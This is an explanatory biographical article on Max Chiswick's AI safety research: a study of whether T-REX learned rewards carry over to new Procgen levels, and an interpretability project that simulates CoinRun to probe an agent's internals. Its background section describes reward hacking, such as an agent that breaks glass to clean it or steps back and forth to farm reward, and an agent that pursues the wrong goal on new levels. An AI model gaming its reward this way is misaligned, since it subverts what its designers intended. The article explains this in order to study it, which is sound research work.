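# Max Chiswick's work on reward learning, reinforcement-learning agents and poker AI

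## Who Max Chiswick was, and the ideas behind his safety research

Max Chiswick was a professional online poker player who later studied and taught poker AI, the writing of computer programs that play poker. In 2020 and 2021 he also worked on two research projects in AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing things their makers and users didn't intend. Both projects involved programs that learn to play simple video games by trial and error. In the 2020 project, Chiswick and two teammates studied whether a program that has learned to tell good play from bad can still do so in game levels it has never seen. In the 2021 project, a team of four tried to find out what happens inside a game-playing program from one moment to the next.

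### Career

Chiswick played poker with friends in high school and started playing online at 18, during the poker boom of the early 2000s. He finished college in 2008. In *AI, poker, and mind games, with Max Chiswick*, an episode of Patrick McKenzie's podcast Complex Systems, he said the boom and the financial crisis made turning professional an easy decision. He played full time until 2013, mostly on the site PokerStars and mostly no-limit Texas hold'em at medium stakes. By his own count, he played about 10 million hands.

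Chiswick reached that figure by playing many tables at once, usually at least 16 and often the PokerStars maximum of 24. A sound player folds most hands immediately (McKenzie put the share at 80% or more), which leaves time for other tables. Software also showed statistics beside each opponent's name, such as how often that player chose to enter a pot. In 2009 Chiswick bet friends that he could play three million hands that year. He still needed nearly a million in December, and he won on the last day after averaging 17 hours a day that month. He later thought he would have improved more by playing fewer tables and making better decisions.

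After poker, Chiswick took a master's degree at the Technion in Israel, with a thesis on computing poker strategies. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta were doing most of the significant research in the area at the time, and he described his own work as a smaller project. He later wrote an online tutorial that explains AI through poker. In 2020 he joined AI Safety Camp, a training programme for newcomers to safety research, and in 2021 he studied the inner workings of game-playing programs with Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun and Joe Kwon. In 2024 he and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who had worked at the trading firm Jane Street, started Poker Camp, a course in which students write programs to play poker and other games. Chiswick died a few weeks after the podcast interview, according to a note McKenzie added to the episode's page in mid-January 2025.

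### AI Safety Camp and its editions

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small teams that each carry out their own research project. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers describe it as primarily a learning-by-doing programme and count 74 teams and 251 participants over its first eight editions. It has since grown. The eleventh edition, held online from January to April 2026, offered 27 projects, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. The camp was much smaller when Chiswick joined, according to AI Safety Camp's figures for its early editions.

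| Edition | Dates | Place | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 20 |
| 2 | 4–14 October 2018 | near Prague | 27 |
| 3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | 28 |
| 4 | 1–10 May 2020 | online | 24 |
| 5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | online | 22 |

Chiswick's project on learned rewards came from the fourth edition of AI Safety Camp, though some listings mistakenly assign it to the second. The camp files the project under the fourth edition in its list of outputs, and Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick introduce themselves in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* as a team from the 2020 virtual camp. The second edition met in person in 2018, and the team based its experiments on two papers that did not appear until 2019.

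*Application deadline EXTENDED to January 19th for AI Safety Camp* invited applications for the fourth camp, which was to be held in Toronto and would have been the first in North America. The *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* later reported that the in-person event was cancelled and that the organisers were putting together a virtual one. Teams normally worked together online for some weeks and then met for ten intensive days, but in 2020 those ten days were online too. In the feedback forms, participants rated their own productivity 3.33 out of 5 on average. The project's results come from three people who were new to research in this field and working remotely, so it makes sense to judge them on that scale.

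Chiswick's project with Sharkey, Braun and Kwon also came out of the camp, one edition later. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists the four as a team alongside another team whose work AI Safety Camp files under its fifth edition, so both date to the first half of 2021. Two members of that other team, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, are also listed as contributors on the slides Sharkey presented, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues. AI Safety Camp also names Chiswick as one of the fifth edition's five organisers.

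### What he said about AI safety in his own name

There is no known statement by Chiswick on when powerful AI might arrive, the risk of catastrophe or how governments should regulate AI. The closest is a comment he left on Manifund, a website where people fund small projects, about a documentary on SB-1047. This 2024 California bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Chiswick wrote that he was "Excited for this, especially 'fostering more informed public discourse'", and complimented the production quality. The phrase he quoted comes from the filmmakers' pitch, in which they promised a balanced account of the bill's supporters and opponents, so his comment doesn't show whether he supported the bill.

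He also gave $600 in total to four projects on Manifund in 2024. The film received $100, and the largest gift, $385, went to a series of 52 video explainers and podcasts on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. His Manifund profile has no comment on the three gifts other than the one to the film. McKenzie's published running order for their conversation lists poker, gambling regulation, poker AI and teaching programmers, but not AI risk.

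In one sentence of their July 2020 draft, Makiievskyi, Chiswick and a third author wrote that the difficulty of specifying rewards points towards the alignment problem, which is that people want AI systems to follow their intentions and values, but this may not work in practice. The draft doesn't indicate which of the three wrote the sentence. Chiswick also helped run a safety camp, but people with a wide range of opinions about how dangerous AI is might do that, and his own opinions remain unknown.

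### Rewards, and how they go wrong

Both of Chiswick's safety projects used CoinRun, a platform game like Sonic the Hedgehog, and it is a convenient example of the ideas behind them. The AI company OpenAI, which made the game, explains the rules in *The generalization challenge*. A small character must reach the single coin at the end of a level, and hitting an obstacle kills it. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

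The *agent* is the program that controls the character. At every time step it receives the picture on the screen and picks an action, such as moving right or jumping. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns pictures into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. CoinRun's is about as simple as such a rule can be: a fixed positive amount, call it c, for taking the coin, and zero for everything else. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the agent play many times and adjusts the network so that actions which tended to come before a high total become more likely. If r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second and so on, the aim is to maximise the expected value of

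r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where n is the number of steps the level lasts. In CoinRun this sum is either c or 0, so its expected value is c times the probability of reaching the coin. (Practical algorithms usually count later rewards for a little less, which also favours speed.) Nobody has to program the jumping. An agent that jumps badly gets fewer coins, and training takes care of the rest.

Many tasks have a reward as clear as this one. Makiievskyi and colleagues mention blackjack, where the reward is the money won or lost on each hand, and CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent earns one point for every step it keeps a pole balanced upright. Their example of a task without an obvious reward is a backflip, which they took from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Most people can recognise a backflip, but it is much harder to write a formula that scores each instant of the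 movement, and a small error in the formula can produce entirely the wrong behaviour.

One way this happens is *reward hacking*, in which the agent collects a high reward by doing something the designer never meant to reward. In the team's example, an agent that earns reward for cleaning up glass breaks as many glass objects as it can so that it has more to clean.

The same trap is easy to build into a platform game. Suppose a designer worries that a single coin at the far end gives the agent too little to learn from, and so awards one point for each step to the right and none for each step to the left. On a level 60 steps long, running straight to the coin earns 60 points and ends the level. Stepping right and left on the same spot until the 1,000 steps run out earns 500. Training that works perfectly will produce an agent that steps back and forth, and its score won't reveal the problem.

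### Learning the reward from people

*Reward learning* replaces the hand-written formula with one that a computer estimates from human behaviour or judgement. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers record someone performing the task and infer a reward function that would explain their behaviour. This requires a person who can perform the task, which is a problem for tasks such as backflips that many people can't do. Christiano and colleagues only needed people to watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better one. They then trained a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict rewards that agree with those choices. Reinforcement learning proceeds as before, but uses the model's predictions instead of the game's score.

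Makiievskyi and colleagues compare the change to one in spam filtering. A filter based on a programmer's list of the typical features of junk mail works to some extent, but a program that learns from messages people have already marked as spam works better.

The idea matters for safety because people only have to judge behaviour, which is often easier than specifying it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) builds a research programme on it. The paper defines the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave as the user intends, and proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then training an agent to maximise it.

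The split creates a weak point, because the agent maximises whatever the reward model predicts, and the model is an estimate from a limited number of examples. If the model overvalues some odd behaviour that never appeared in the clips, reinforcement learning is good at finding it. Such an error is also harder to spot by inspection than one in a hand-written formula, because the reward model is another large neural network.

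### New levels

How much such errors matter depends on how far the agent strays from the situations that produced the training data. For a long time, RL researchers had trouble measuring this. Atari games, a favourite test, repeat the same levels in the same order, so an agent with a high score may have memorised them. An agent trained on a single CoinRun level could learn to jump at steps 12 and 31 and take the coin every time without responding to the obstacles. If the designer then moved an obstacle, the agent would run into it. This is *overfitting*, in which the network learns the particulars of its training levels but no skill that carries over to others. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* criticises researchers for still scoring agents on their training environments, and likens this to grading a supervised-learning system on its training data.

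In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Julian Togelius, Sebastian Risi and colleagues described how agents trained on one fixed level usually failed on new ones, and how even slight modifications to a level could spoil their play. They tried using a program to generate new levels throughout training. This helped agents cope with new levels of the same general kind, but only in some games. Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun, turned this approach into a standard test in which an agent trains on one batch of generated levels and researchers score it on another. According to Makiievskyi and colleagues, the Procgen results show that agents do better on unseen levels when they train on more distinct levels.

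An agent can keep its skills in a new setting without keeping the intended goal. Koch and his teammates at the 2021 camp trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* reports that the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout, but taking the coin and reaching the end had earned exactly the same rewards in training, so those rewards could not favour one goal over the other.

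Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that many safety failures come from wrong behaviour in circumstances unlike those of training, that such circumstances are bound to arise in general settings, and that no reward function designed or learned in advance can deal with all of them. He proposes that researchers work on detecting unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun result supports at least part of this, since the agent pursued the wrong goal despite a perfect reward function. The matter is still unsettled in 2026. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* starts from the premise that the field lacks a principled account of how agents will behave in new environments. Its experiments cover more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments. Conspicuous features of the surroundings strongly influenced what the agents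 pursued, and goals from early in training could persist and shape later ones.

Reward learning adds a second network that can overfit. A reward model that has seen recordings from a few dozen CoinRun levels may have learned that approaching the coin is good, or it may have learned some feature of those levels that happened to coincide with good play. The two are hard to tell apart on the training levels, but on new levels the second kind of model will reward the wrong things, and an agent trained on those rewards will learn the wrong things. Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick set out to find which kind of model existing methods produce.

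## Testing whether learned rewards carry over to new game levels

Researchers test whether a reward model generalises by fitting it to play from one set of levels and checking whether its predictions are worse on another. Atari games repeat the same levels, so a reward model could do well on them by memorising which images appear in good runs. Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick therefore used Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how much practice agents need and how well they generalise. Cobbe and colleagues considered coping with Procgen's varied levels harder and more relevant than overfitting to a few fixed ones. Their agents learned from the game's true score, which Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick replaced with a learned reward.

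Makiievskyi and colleagues write in the README for their code that they investigated two reward-learning methods. Their July 2020 draft, which still has placeholders for plots, gives results for only one, T-REX. The draft ends with a plan to try two older methods next, by Christiano and colleagues (2017) and Ibarz and colleagues (2018), so the second method was probably one of these.

### How T-REX learns a reward

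*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), a method that learns from *demonstrations*, or recorded runs of play, without further human help. T-REX needs only the pictures from each run and a ranking of the runs from worst to best. In the earlier method of Christiano and colleagues, people compare clips while the agent is still training, and Brown and colleagues say this requires thousands of judgements. Ibarz and colleagues combined such comparisons with demonstrations, but their method also needs a record of the demonstrator's actions.

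The ranking lets an agent do better than the player it learns from. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods search for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so an agent that learns from a mediocre player will also be mediocre. Even a reward of zero everywhere meets that criterion, since it makes every demonstration optimal. A single ranked pair rules out that reward, because the better run must have a higher total reward than the worse one.

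The reward model takes in a picture from the game and puts out a number. Write R_i for the sum of these numbers over run i, and R_j for the sum over run j. T-REX converts the two sums into a probability that run j is the better one:

P(j beats i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

If the ranking puts j above i, the loss for this pair is −log P, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Suppose R_j = 2 and R_i = 1. Then P = 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two sums were swapped, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training therefore raises the predicted reward of whatever appears in better runs and lowers it for whatever appears in worse ones. Reinforcement learning begins only after the reward model is finished.

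P depends only on the difference between R_j and R_i. If two recordings have the same length, adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises both sums equally and leaves P unchanged. The ranking therefore doesn't set a zero point for the learned reward, so a negative prediction doesn't necessarily mean that something bad happened.

Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. T-REX gets more pairs by cutting the runs into *snippets* and training on pairs of those. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs, with snippets 50 to 100 observations long. Each snippet is given the rank of the run it came from. Many labels are therefore wrong, because a clumsy stretch of a good run still ranks above a skillful stretch of a bad one.

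For Atari, Brown and colleagues also restricted when the snippets could start. They picked a snippet from the worse run at random, then picked one from the better run that started at the same time or later. They found that this worked better than unrestricted sampling, and suggested that the likely reasons were that it avoids comparing the late part of a bad run with the early part of a good one and encourages rewards that rise as the player progresses.

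The rule also makes a snippet's timing a strong clue to its label. For example, a 100-step run has 81 possible starting points for a 20-step snippet. With two such runs, if T-REX picks evenly among the permitted starts, the snippet from the better run starts later in about 94% of pairs and at the same step in the rest. A reward model that only output the current step number would get those 94% right without learning anything about the game.

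T-REX doesn't require this rule. Brown and colleagues don't mention it for their robot simulations, and *TROFI* (2025), a method that builds on T-REX, starts its snippets at random timesteps. When snippets are sampled freely, time helps only if better runs tend to last longer. Makiievskyi and colleagues rewrote the core of T-REX for Procgen, starting from code that handled both Atari and the robot simulations. Their draft doesn't specify which sampling method they used.

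Brown and colleagues' T-REX agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, averaging 221 points in Breakout against a best demonstration of 32. But they scored nothing in Hero, and in Pong the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned reward stays accurate for play much better than the demonstrations in the same game, whereas Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick asked whether it stays accurate in levels not shown in the demonstrations.

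### The experiment

The team played the Procgen games themselves, then chose four that differ in gameplay and rewards: CoinRun, Fruitbot, Starpilot and Bigfish. In Fruitbot, the player collects fruit and loses points for picking up other things, such as eggs. Starpilot is a side-scrolling shooter, and in Bigfish a small fish grows by eating other fish.

Makiievskyi and colleagues then built the following pipeline for each game.

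1. They trained agents on the true score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and saved copies of the agents at various points in training. Early copies played badly and later ones played better.
2. They recorded 2,000 demonstrations on 2,000 different levels, choosing a saved copy at random for each. They set aside 1,500 demonstrations for training and 500 for testing.
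3. They trained T-REX reward models on 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 of the training demonstrations, with five random selections for each number.
4. They modified PPO to use the reward model's predictions in place of the true score, and trained new agents with it.

The team ranked the runs by their true scores instead of having people rank them, a sensible simplification that takes human error out of the test. They expected models trained on more demonstrations to do better and models trained on only a few to overfit.

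However, the ranking is less informative in Procgen than in Atari. Each demonstration comes from a different level, so a high score may reflect good play or just a level where points are easier to get. In CoinRun, runs also tie often because each earns either the full reward or nothing. If eight of twelve runs reach the coin, 34 of the 66 pairs are ties. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX could tolerate up to around 15% wrongly ordered pairs in one robot simulation, but that result doesn't show how well it would handle ties or differences between levels.

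### What the team found

The team measured the reward models in two ways. *Accuracy* was how often a model, given snippets from two runs, picked the one from the run with the higher total score. *Correlation* was how closely the predicted rewards followed the true ones. Accuracy was decent, but the correlations were erratic and sometimes strongly negative, meaning predicted reward fell as true reward rose. Training new agents on the learned rewards gave very poor results.

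Neither measure is ideal. Accuracy relies on the same borrowed labels as the training, so a shortcut that works in training can also score well in the test. Correlation can underrate a good reward model. CoinRun gives a reward only for the coin. A reward model that also gave a little for each step towards the coin, and took the same amount back for each step away, would match the true reward poorly from step to step but could still teach an agent to play perfectly.

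Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was working on a better measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and sent the team his unpublished paper and code. In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2022) groups EPIC with other measures of the distance between reward functions. EPIC first removes differences that don't affect which behaviour is best, such as overall scale or the kind of step-by-step bonus just described, and then compares what remains. The team spent a few days trying to add EPIC to their pipeline but failed. They suspected that their training objective might not be good enough.

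The agents' poor performance is stronger evidence than either number, since learned rewards are meant for training agents. But it doesn't settle the original question. A failure to generalise would mean that the reward models did worse on new levels than on those they trained on. The team didn't report results for the two separately, so the models may have been equally bad on both. The draft also doesn't report whether more demonstrations helped.

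### Rewards that track time

The team found a likely cause when they plotted the predictions over sample runs. The reward models gave negative reward at the start of a run and gradually more as it went on, in what the team called a "U" shape. They concluded that the models were learning almost nothing about the games and that a simple rule of giving more reward to later steps could account for their performance.

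Such a rule can rank runs perfectly. Suppose a reward model scores three invented runs from a game in which good players survive longer, giving −1 for each of the first ten steps and +1 for each later step.

| Run | Steps survived | True score | Predicted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 15 | 1 | −5 |
| Middling | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Good | 100 | 11 | 80 |

The predicted order is right for all three pairs, although the model has not learned what earns points. The same rule would fail in CoinRun, where a run that takes the coin at step 60 gets a predicted total of 40, while a run that gets stuck until the 1,000-step limit gets 980. Across many such runs, predicted reward would be highest where true reward was zero, which is one way to get a strongly negative correlation. An agent trained on this reward would learn to stay alive and avoid the coin.

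Even without the time rule, a reward model can go wrong here because its zero point is arbitrary. For Atari, Brown and colleagues squeezed the predicted rewards to between 0 and 1 before training the new agent on them, so every extra step earned a reward. That does little harm in games where surviving longer usually means scoring more, but it would discourage an agent from finishing a CoinRun level, because success ends the level and the agent stops collecting rewards. The draft doesn't indicate whether the team kept this step, but it could have made the new agents fail even if the reward model had learned the right ranking.

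The team came to doubt T-REX itself. After rereading the paper, they saw little evidence that its agents learned anything beyond surviving longer, which mostly means a higher score in the original test environments. The Pong result supports this criticism, but one of the robot tasks is evidence against it. Brown and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, on recordings that all lasted exactly 1,000 steps, so length could not have distinguished good runs from bad. The T-REX agents still ran significantly farther than the demonstrations. The criticism is more convincing for video games, where Brown and colleagues used the restricted snippets.

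### The team's explanations

The reward model received only pictures, so it must have used something on the screen to tell how far along the run was. The team mainly suspected the background. Procgen picks its backgrounds from a fixed collection, so a model could learn what early and late parts of them look like and recognise them in new levels. Brown and colleagues had covered up the score and the number of lives in Atari to keep their model from using similar clues. The team planned to remove the backgrounds, which would have tested their suspicion directly, but had not yet done so.

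The models could also use other clues, some of them legitimate. The fish in Bigfish grows as it eats, so a model that correctly rewards a large fish will predict more reward later in a good run. In CoinRun, later pictures usually show places closer to the coin. A rising curve could therefore mean that a model tracks progress and not just time. To test this, one could compare a run that advances steadily with an equally long one in which the character wanders near the start. If the prediction rises in both, the model is tracking something other than progress.

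Another possibility was that T-REX doesn't work on generated levels. To check, the team arranged Procgen levels in fixed sequences, as in an Atari game, but had no solid results when they wrote the draft.

T-REX labels each pair of snippets by the ranking of the whole runs they come from. In their most informative experiment, which they described as a way to "cheat", they instead used the true rewards within the snippets. The reward models became much better in various games. The draft gives no figures for this, but if the result is right, the network could learn a useful reward from Procgen images when it had accurate labels. That would mean generated levels didn't prevent reward learning, and that the labels snippets inherit from whole runs were probably a large part of the problem.

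A coding error could still explain a good deal. The experiment makes a fault in the network or the image processing less likely, since both versions presumably shared that code. But a fault in how the program ranked the runs or chose the snippets would have disappeared along with the inherited labels, so it would look just like a weakness of T-REX. The obvious check is to run the rewritten program on Atari and compare its scores with the published ones. The team listed an Atari test among the things it had tried or planned, but gave no result.

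Even with the accurate labels, the predicted total in Fruitbot rose when the agent collected fruit, as it should, but didn't fall when the agent picked up something harmful. The team first thought this was because trained agents avoid harmful objects too well to provide many examples. That explanation didn't satisfy them, because they had deliberately included bad runs, many of which lost points, and adding more of them in early trials didn't help.

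The missing zero point suggests another explanation. A model that gives 2 for fruit, 1 for empty space and 0 for an egg ranks snippets of equal length exactly as one that gives 1, 0 and −1. In the first model, the running total never falls, even though the model has learned that eggs are bad. Checking whether an egg scores lower than empty space would show whether a model had learned this, but the team didn't report that comparison. Their training objective included regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, which may have held the predictions near zero and made this explanation less likely. Early on, they had tried making all predictions positive by taking their absolute value. This removed some of the negative correlations, but they found little justification for it and dropped it.

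### Later research

Later studies make the team's suspicions more plausible, though they can't confirm them for Procgen. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined reward models with saliency methods, which estimate how much each part of a picture affects the output. They found that the models often relied on incidental features of their environment. A background that reveals the time would be one such feature. Michaud and colleagues also warn that existing interpretability methods often pick up irrelevant changes in the reward, so a saliency map of the team's models might not have shown whether the suspicions were right.

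*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), reports similarly poor results for new agents. Researchers had mostly judged learned rewards by the agent that trained alongside the reward model. McKinney and colleagues instead trained a new agent from scratch with the finished reward, and found that it can fail to learn the intended behaviour. How badly it fails depends partly on the design of the reward model. They argue that a reward which works only for its original agent hasn't really captured the task. At most it has helped to train one policy, and it may be useless to someone who wants to train a different network or use a stronger algorithm.

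T-REX always involves this harder test, because its reward model is fully trained before the new agent starts learning. Nobody corrects the model if it then gives too much reward to something new that the agent tries, and this can happen even on a level that appeared many times in the model's training data. The team's new agents may therefore have failed because their behaviour differed from the behaviour in that data, whether or not the levels were also new.

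Reward models for language models, which score written answers, have similar problems. *Generalization Analogies*, a 2023 study, presents 69 pairs of training and test conditions that differ in some systematic way. The reward models didn't learn by default to judge whether an answer follows the user's instructions, and instead favoured answers written in personas that resemble internet text. As with the "U" curves, the models had learned something that accompanied good answers in training, and measuring accuracy on familiar examples would not have revealed it.

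Researchers are also still working on this problem in simple environments. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study agents that observe their true reward in some situations and have to estimate it in others. The Procgen reward models, by contrast, had to learn from rankings of whole runs which moments had earned points, and then apply that to new levels.

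## Looking inside a game-playing agent by simulating its world

The reward-learning team could only guess what its networks had learned from the game's images. Chiswick's 2021 project tried to answer that kind of question directly for a network that plays CoinRun. Apart from the slides by Chiswick and colleagues, the main record is *Saliency as causality*, a web article marked as an unfinished draft. It has no author list, and its contributions section still contains the template's sample text. The same team almost certainly wrote it, because the method, the game and several experiments match the slides, and Braun has said that an article of this kind was in progress. There is no known finished version, code or record of which parts Chiswick did.

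The project fits research that Sharkey was already doing. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* grant report describes a $44,668 grant for him to study how to monitor an agent's internal processes while it runs, so that people could detect undesirable ones and respond. He had studied neural computation, and the draft borrows several ideas from neuroscience. He and Braun later worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Sharkey is also the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of that field.

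### Why agents are harder to examine than image classifiers

An image classifier passes a picture through layers of artificial neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before. This arithmetic is smooth, so a computer can work backwards from any neuron to find the *gradient*, which is how much the neuron's activity would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. *Feature visualization* uses the gradient to alter a picture, step by step, until it excites the neuron as strongly as possible. The result suggests what the neuron responds to. A *saliency map* instead marks the most influential pixels in the unaltered picture.

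The draft uses a light switch to explain why this isn't enough for an agent. The agent presses the switch, the light comes on, and neurons that respond to light become active. The action caused that activity, but no connection inside the network leads from the action to those neurons. The effect travelled through the room. If a is the action, x the next picture and v the activity of a visual neuron, then

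∂v/∂a = ∂v/∂x × ∂x/∂a.

The first factor on the right is easy to compute because the picture is an input to the network. The second depends on how the environment turns actions into pictures, and CoinRun is an ordinary program that provides no gradients.

An agent can also use its environment as memory. An agent that has turned on a light doesn't need to store that fact in its hidden state (the activity that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next), because it can see that the room is lit. The team called this *external memory*. Feature visualization tends to produce unrealistic pictures, which would destroy any such information.

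Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by studying single images. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Rupprecht and colleagues trained a network to generate realistic game screens, then searched for individual screens that mattered to the agent, such as those where it could gain or lose a lot. In 2020, another group studied a CoinRun agent, choosing one without memory so that they could analyse one image at a time. Ordinary feature visualization gave them only clouds of colour, but with real screens from the game they could identify parts of the network that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

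### Building the simulator

Sharkey, Chiswick and their teammates replaced the game with a neural network that imitates it. They used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which has two parts. An encoder compresses an example into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the example from z. In its standard form, a VAE minimises

reconstruction error + KL(q(z | example) ‖ N(0, I)).

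The second term measures how far q, the encoder's range of likely vectors for an example, is from a standard bell curve, N(0, I). It keeps the vectors close together, so a new z drawn from the same region should also decode into something plausible.

Here each example was a stretch of play, and the decoder contained the agent itself:

1. The encoder compresses a recorded stretch of CoinRun into z.
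2. The simulator, a recurrent network with 1,024 units, uses z to produce a picture.
3. The trained agent takes in the picture, updates its hidden state and picks an action.
4. The simulator takes in the action and produces the next picture. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the end of the run.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the simulator to make the result more like the recording. The agent's own weights stay frozen.

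Every step is now part of one large network, so gradients can flow back from a late action through the simulated game and the agent to earlier pictures, hidden states and z.

This only helps if the simulated game responds to the agent's actions. A simulator trained on recordings of a skilled agent could learn to show a typical successful run regardless of what the agent does. To check this, the team replaced the trained agent with an untrained one, and then with a simple rule that always jumped right. They report that the simulated game stayed roughly realistic in all cases. This is encouraging, but they judged it by eye, and a simulation can look right even if the details a jump depends on are wrong.

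### Searching for revealing runs

With the simulator trained, the team could search for runs with a chosen property. Let τ(z) be the run that the decoder produces from z, and let f be a number that measures the property. The search is for

z* = argmax f(τ(z)),

the latent vector whose run has the highest f. The computer starts from some z and repeatedly moves it a small distance along the gradient of f. It never alters pixels directly, which helps to keep the pictures realistic.

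Several of the targets use the agent's *value* output, its running estimate of future reward. In CoinRun, this is roughly the agent's estimated chance of reaching the coin.

| What the team searched for | Quantity f |
| --- | --- |
| High or low value | The value output, or its negative |
| Rising or falling value | Value in the second half of the run minus value in the first, or the reverse |
| A set series of actions | How well the agent's actions match the series |
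| An active or inactive neuron | The activity of one neuron in the hidden state, or its negative |

Falling value is probably the most useful of these for safety. If the value output averages 0.9 in the first half of a run and 0.2 in the second, something went wrong that the agent did not predict. The team suggested using such searches to find unexpected failures. The searches could also find odd behaviour, such as an agent that keeps moving backwards.

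Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) published a related method in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their VAE encodes the agent's observations together with the outcomes of its behaviour, and they follow gradients through the latent space to create plausible situations that the agent has not encountered.

### From single neurons to directions

The search worked less well for explaining single neurons. The team could find runs that strongly activated a neuron in the hidden state, but for most neurons they couldn't tell what the runs had in common. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with animals, where many neurons respond to a mixture of task features.

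A mixture can still be readable from several neurons together. Suppose one neuron's activity is b + s and another's is b − s, where b is the closeness of a buzzsaw and s is the character's speed. Neither neuron reveals b on its own, but the average of the two is b, and half their difference is s. Each combination is a *direction* in the space of possible hidden states.

The team found directions using principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activity. In the example, PCA would find the right two directions as long as b and s vary independently and by different amounts. If buzzsaws mostly appeared when the character was moving fast, PCA would mix the two directions up. The team reported that runs optimised for directions looked more meaningful than runs optimised for single neurons, but the draft has a placeholder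 ("XYZ") where it should give the directions' meanings.

They then used saliency maps to connect the directions to behaviour. If g is the gradient of an action's score with respect to the hidden state, and d is a direction, then g · d measures how much a small push along d would raise that score. In one run, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the 20th step. Just before the jump, both the buzzsaw on the screen and the buzzsaw direction in the hidden state contribute to the decision to jump.

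The draft's title treats saliency as causality, which goes too far. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing a buzzsaw. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reviews how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and finds that the explanations are often subjective and unfalsifiable. After experiments on Atari games, it recommends using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those separately.

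### Swapping buzzsaws and boxes

The team did try such a test. In CoinRun the character can land safely on a box but dies on a buzzsaw. Whenever the agent's hidden state was about to move in the buzzsaw direction, the team moved it in the box direction instead. If Δh is the change in the hidden state, and both directions have length 1, one way to write this is

Δh′ = Δh − c·d_buzzsaw + c·d_box, where c = Δh · d_buzzsaw.

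If the labels are right, the edited agent should treat buzzsaws as boxes. The team reported that it jumped onto buzzsaws "much more often". Editing the agent is the right kind of experiment. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, which the slides cite, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) work through six typical questions about an agent and show that observation alone can't answer any of them.

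But the draft leaves the statistics blank. A note calls for a bar chart of deaths by buzzsaw and landings on boxes, with and without the swap, and there are no figures. Even a large rise in buzzsaw deaths would need a comparison, because tampering with the hidden state might just make the agent clumsy. The 2020 group had made that comparison for its memoryless agent. After the researchers edited the network to ignore buzzsaws, the share of levels that the agent failed because of them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, over 10,000 levels. Failures caused by enemies hardly changed, so the edit had affected the intended skill and little else. (It was only partly successful. With truly invisible buzzsaws, the figure was 32.20%.)

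A second swap in the draft is harder to interpret. The team replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm, and the agent died in chasms much more often. They explained that it behaved as if it were about to land on an island. But the swap as described should have made islands look like open chasms to the agent, whereas their explanation would make sense if open chasms looked like islands. The draft may have the two directions reversed, but nobody can check without code or figures.

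### Limits and a proposed use for safety

The team simplified the simulation by replacing CoinRun's backgrounds with plain black. Simulated runs still sometimes continued after the character had taken the coin, when the level should have ended. A network of that size seemed unable to simulate CaveFlyer, a Procgen game with more complicated motion, although the team didn't finish training a simulator for it. They expected newer designs to do better. *Action-Conditioned World Model for CoinRun*, for example, predicts the game with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

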